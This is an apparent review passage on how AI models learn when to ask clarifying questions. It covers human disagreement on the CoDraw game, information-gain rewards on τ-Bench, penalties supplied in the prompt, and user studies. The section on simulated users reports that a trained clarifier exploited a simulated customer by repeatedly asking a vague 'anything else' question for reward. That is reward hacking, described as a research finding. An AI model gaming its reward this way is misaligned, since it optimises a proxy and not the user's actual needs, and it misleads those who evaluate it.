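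One test of this used CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a picture and the other recreates it with clip art. Three people read 90 moments from recorded games and decided at each whether to ask a clarifying question. The original player had asked in half of them, while the readers' rates ranged from 36% to 85%. Agreement among the readers was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It fell to 0.06 when the original player's decisions were included.

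The readers' decisions had an average F1 score of 0.51 against the original player's, while asking every time would have scored 0.67. Madureira and Schlangen note that 0.51 is not far above the best score of a trained model, 0.41. But questions make up only about 11% of the player's turns in ordinary games, and if the model's test had that proportion, asking every time would have scored about 0.20 on it. The comparison therefore understates what the model had learned. The pilot is small, and they call it preliminary, but agreement was also low in an earlier study they cite, in which three people who read scripted dialogues with missing words agreed on 39% of the decisions.

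Madureira and Schlangen, drawing on earlier work by Rieser and Lemon, describe other limits of recordings. A transcript doesn't show how uncertain the speaker was. It shows only the choice the speaker made, so a model can't learn what another choice would have led to. Supervised training also treats each decision separately, although a question's value depends on what happens later in the dialogue.

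Results from Li and colleagues suggest that imitation can fail even with well-chosen examples. They trained models of two sizes on conversations selected to include clarifying questions, and neither asked any in a test on financial tables.

A good reply to the argument from disagreement is that a useful system doesn't have to ask when a person would, as Madureira and Schlangen accept, and people may disagree most when the choice hardly matters. In the voicemail problem, asking and saving are worth the same at a belief of about 0.75, so two sensible operators could choose differently and do equally well. Training on outcomes would ignore such differences. Madureira and Schlangen see reinforcement learning as a better framework because the system takes part in the conversation, but they point out that it is somewhat circular, since it needs a simulated user who already behaves like a person.

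### Rewarding information

A reward that arrives only at the end of a conversation doesn't show which question helped. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, score each question separately. They used τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent uses the tools of a shop or an airline while a language model plays the customer. They added a second, small model, the clarifier, which reads the conversation after each tool call and either does nothing or writes a question for the customer.

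The clarifier's reward for a question $Q$ and reply $A$ is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

where $G$ is a written description of what the customer really wants, $L$ is its length in tokens and $x$ is the conversation so far. The probabilities come from the clarifier itself. If it doesn't ask, nothing changes and the reward is zero.

In one case, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of trainers and pay with a gift card. Asking whether the customer still wanted the grey leather pair earned a reward of −0.05, because the reply only repeated known facts. Asking how the customer wanted to pay earned 0.65, because the reply contained the card's number, which made each token of the description almost twice as probable on average. There is no explicit penalty for asking, but a useless question can earn a slightly negative reward.

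Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on 500 shop conversations and tested it on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent discussed below is Qwen3-8B.

| | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clarifier | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained clarifier | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
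| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| Customer explains everything at the start | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0 |

Training cut the number of questions by two-thirds and made them more useful. The third row is more evidence against judging a question by itself, at least for the airline. But the gains in completed tasks are small, at two tasks in the shop (1.8 percentage points) and one or two in the airline (three points). Most failures had nothing to do with missing information (last row), so no clarifier could have helped this agent much.

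Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task and only 0.3 extra steps. That average gives the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 115 shop tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 2.6 points instead of 3.7.

The researchers also varied the maximum number of questions the agent could ask. Success rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They suggest that extra exchanges clutter the conversation and distract the agent. If so, too many questions would lower the success rate even if users didn't mind answering them.

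The clarifier also asks questions only after the agent has used a tool, which can be too late. In one task, the customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", and it was unclear whether that limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked which the customer meant.

Li and colleagues reward information in a similar way, but they measure it with a frozen copy of the model, since a measure that depends on the model in training shifts as the model changes. They add a fixed bonus or penalty, based on human labels that mark each query as ambiguous or clear:

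| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear query | −0.30 | 0 |

Removing this bonus made the model ask about far fewer ambiguous queries. Rewarding informative questions has no effect on a conversation in which the model never asks one, so most of the incentive to ask came from the bonus. The penalty is the same whether the model asks one question or several.

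### A price the model can read

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, make the price explicit. Their reward is

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha\, n - \beta\, w$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, $n$ is the number of clarifying questions and $w$ is the number of words in the final answer. The model sees $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in its prompt and can ask, answer for one meaning or list answers for several.

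Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, a guess has an expected accuracy of 50, and either asking a question or listing both answers raises it to 100. The list takes 20 extra words. If $\alpha$ is 10 and $\beta$ is 1, asking is worth 90 and listing 80, so the model should ask. If $\alpha$ rises to 30, asking is worth 70, so the model should list both. If $\alpha$ is 60 and $\beta$ is 3, asking and listing are each worth 40 and a guess is worth 50, so the model should guess. A driver who listens to the answers might want a high $\beta$, since long lists are hard to follow by ear.

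The researchers trained Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, on ambiguous factual questions and on questions about financial documents. In a single conversation, a lucky guess can get a higher reward than a clarifying question, so the researchers found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the possible meanings and trained the model on the best conversations that followed it. They report that prompted models failed to adjust to the penalties in the reward, even when they reasoned step by step. The trained model did adjust, got higher rewards and handled penalties it had not seen in training.

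The older dialogue planners also subtracted a fixed penalty for each question, but they needed a new policy whenever the penalty changed, as when the voicemail penalty was raised from 1.3 to 1.5. A model that takes the penalty as input can serve both hurried and patient callers, which partly answers Paek's objection that a fixed reward assumes a fixed kind of caller. Someone still has to set the penalties, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring them from users' behaviour to future work.

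The next table shows how often models asked clarifying questions about ambiguous and clear queries. The first two rows come from a test on short passages, and the others come from a test on financial questions. Li and colleagues quote the figures for Berant and colleagues, whose test set had a different mix of queries.

| | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|
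| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 16% | 10% |
| Wu and colleagues: penalty for length | 53% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted to reason | 33% | 41% |
| Li and colleagues: fixed bonus and penalty | 87% | 26% |
| Berant and colleagues: price in the prompt | 43% | 21% |
| Berant and colleagues: best choices in hindsight | 44% | 16% |

A fixed penalty for asking can produce too many questions when most queries are clear. Only 16% of queries are ambiguous in the financial dataset that Li and colleagues used. If the test had contained the same share, their model would have asked about 14 ambiguous queries and 22 clear ones in every 100, so about 60% of its questions would have been unnecessary. Its answers were still much better than those of the model that never asked, with an F1 score of 0.795 against 0.581.

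The last row shows why a policy shouldn't be judged by how many ambiguous queries it asks about. Even choosing the best action in hindsight meant asking about fewer than half of them, because under some penalties it was better to guess or list several answers. A model trained on labels learns to ask whenever a query is ambiguous, however much the question burdens the user.

### From simulated users to people

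NJFun learned from 311 calls by real people, choosing between only two actions at each decision. Newer methods let the model write any question, and they need far more training conversations. For the factual questions alone, Berant and colleagues ran 192 conversations for each of 1,776 training queries, or at least 340,000 per round. Real people could hardly supply that many, so language models simulate the users in all these experiments.

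A model can learn to exploit a simulated user's habits. When Deng and colleagues first trained their clarifier with τ-Bench's standard customer, it learned to keep asking whether the customer would like to add anything else. This vague question earned high rewards because the simulated customer responded by revealing the next part of its goal. They then switched to a stricter customer for training, who answers such questions with "No, that's all". They still tested the clarifier with the standard customer, so the results don't show how it would cope with people who volunteer little. Andukuri and colleagues found that their model's advantage held up when other language models played the user. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on one simulator, but it could still depend on habits that the simulators share.

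Wu and colleagues recruited 201 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or their trained model. People were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the original and spent 10.4% less time. They also took 15.6% less time than with the prompted model, which one participant said asked "the same questions over and over". One person who used the trained model praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", though another complained of having to repeat information.

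This is a better result than NJFun's, where callers succeeded more often but were no more satisfied. But story writing suits an assistant that asks questions, because people often start with only a rough idea of what they want. Participants also had to take at least eight turns, so the study could not show whether someone who wanted a quick answer would have tolerated the questions.
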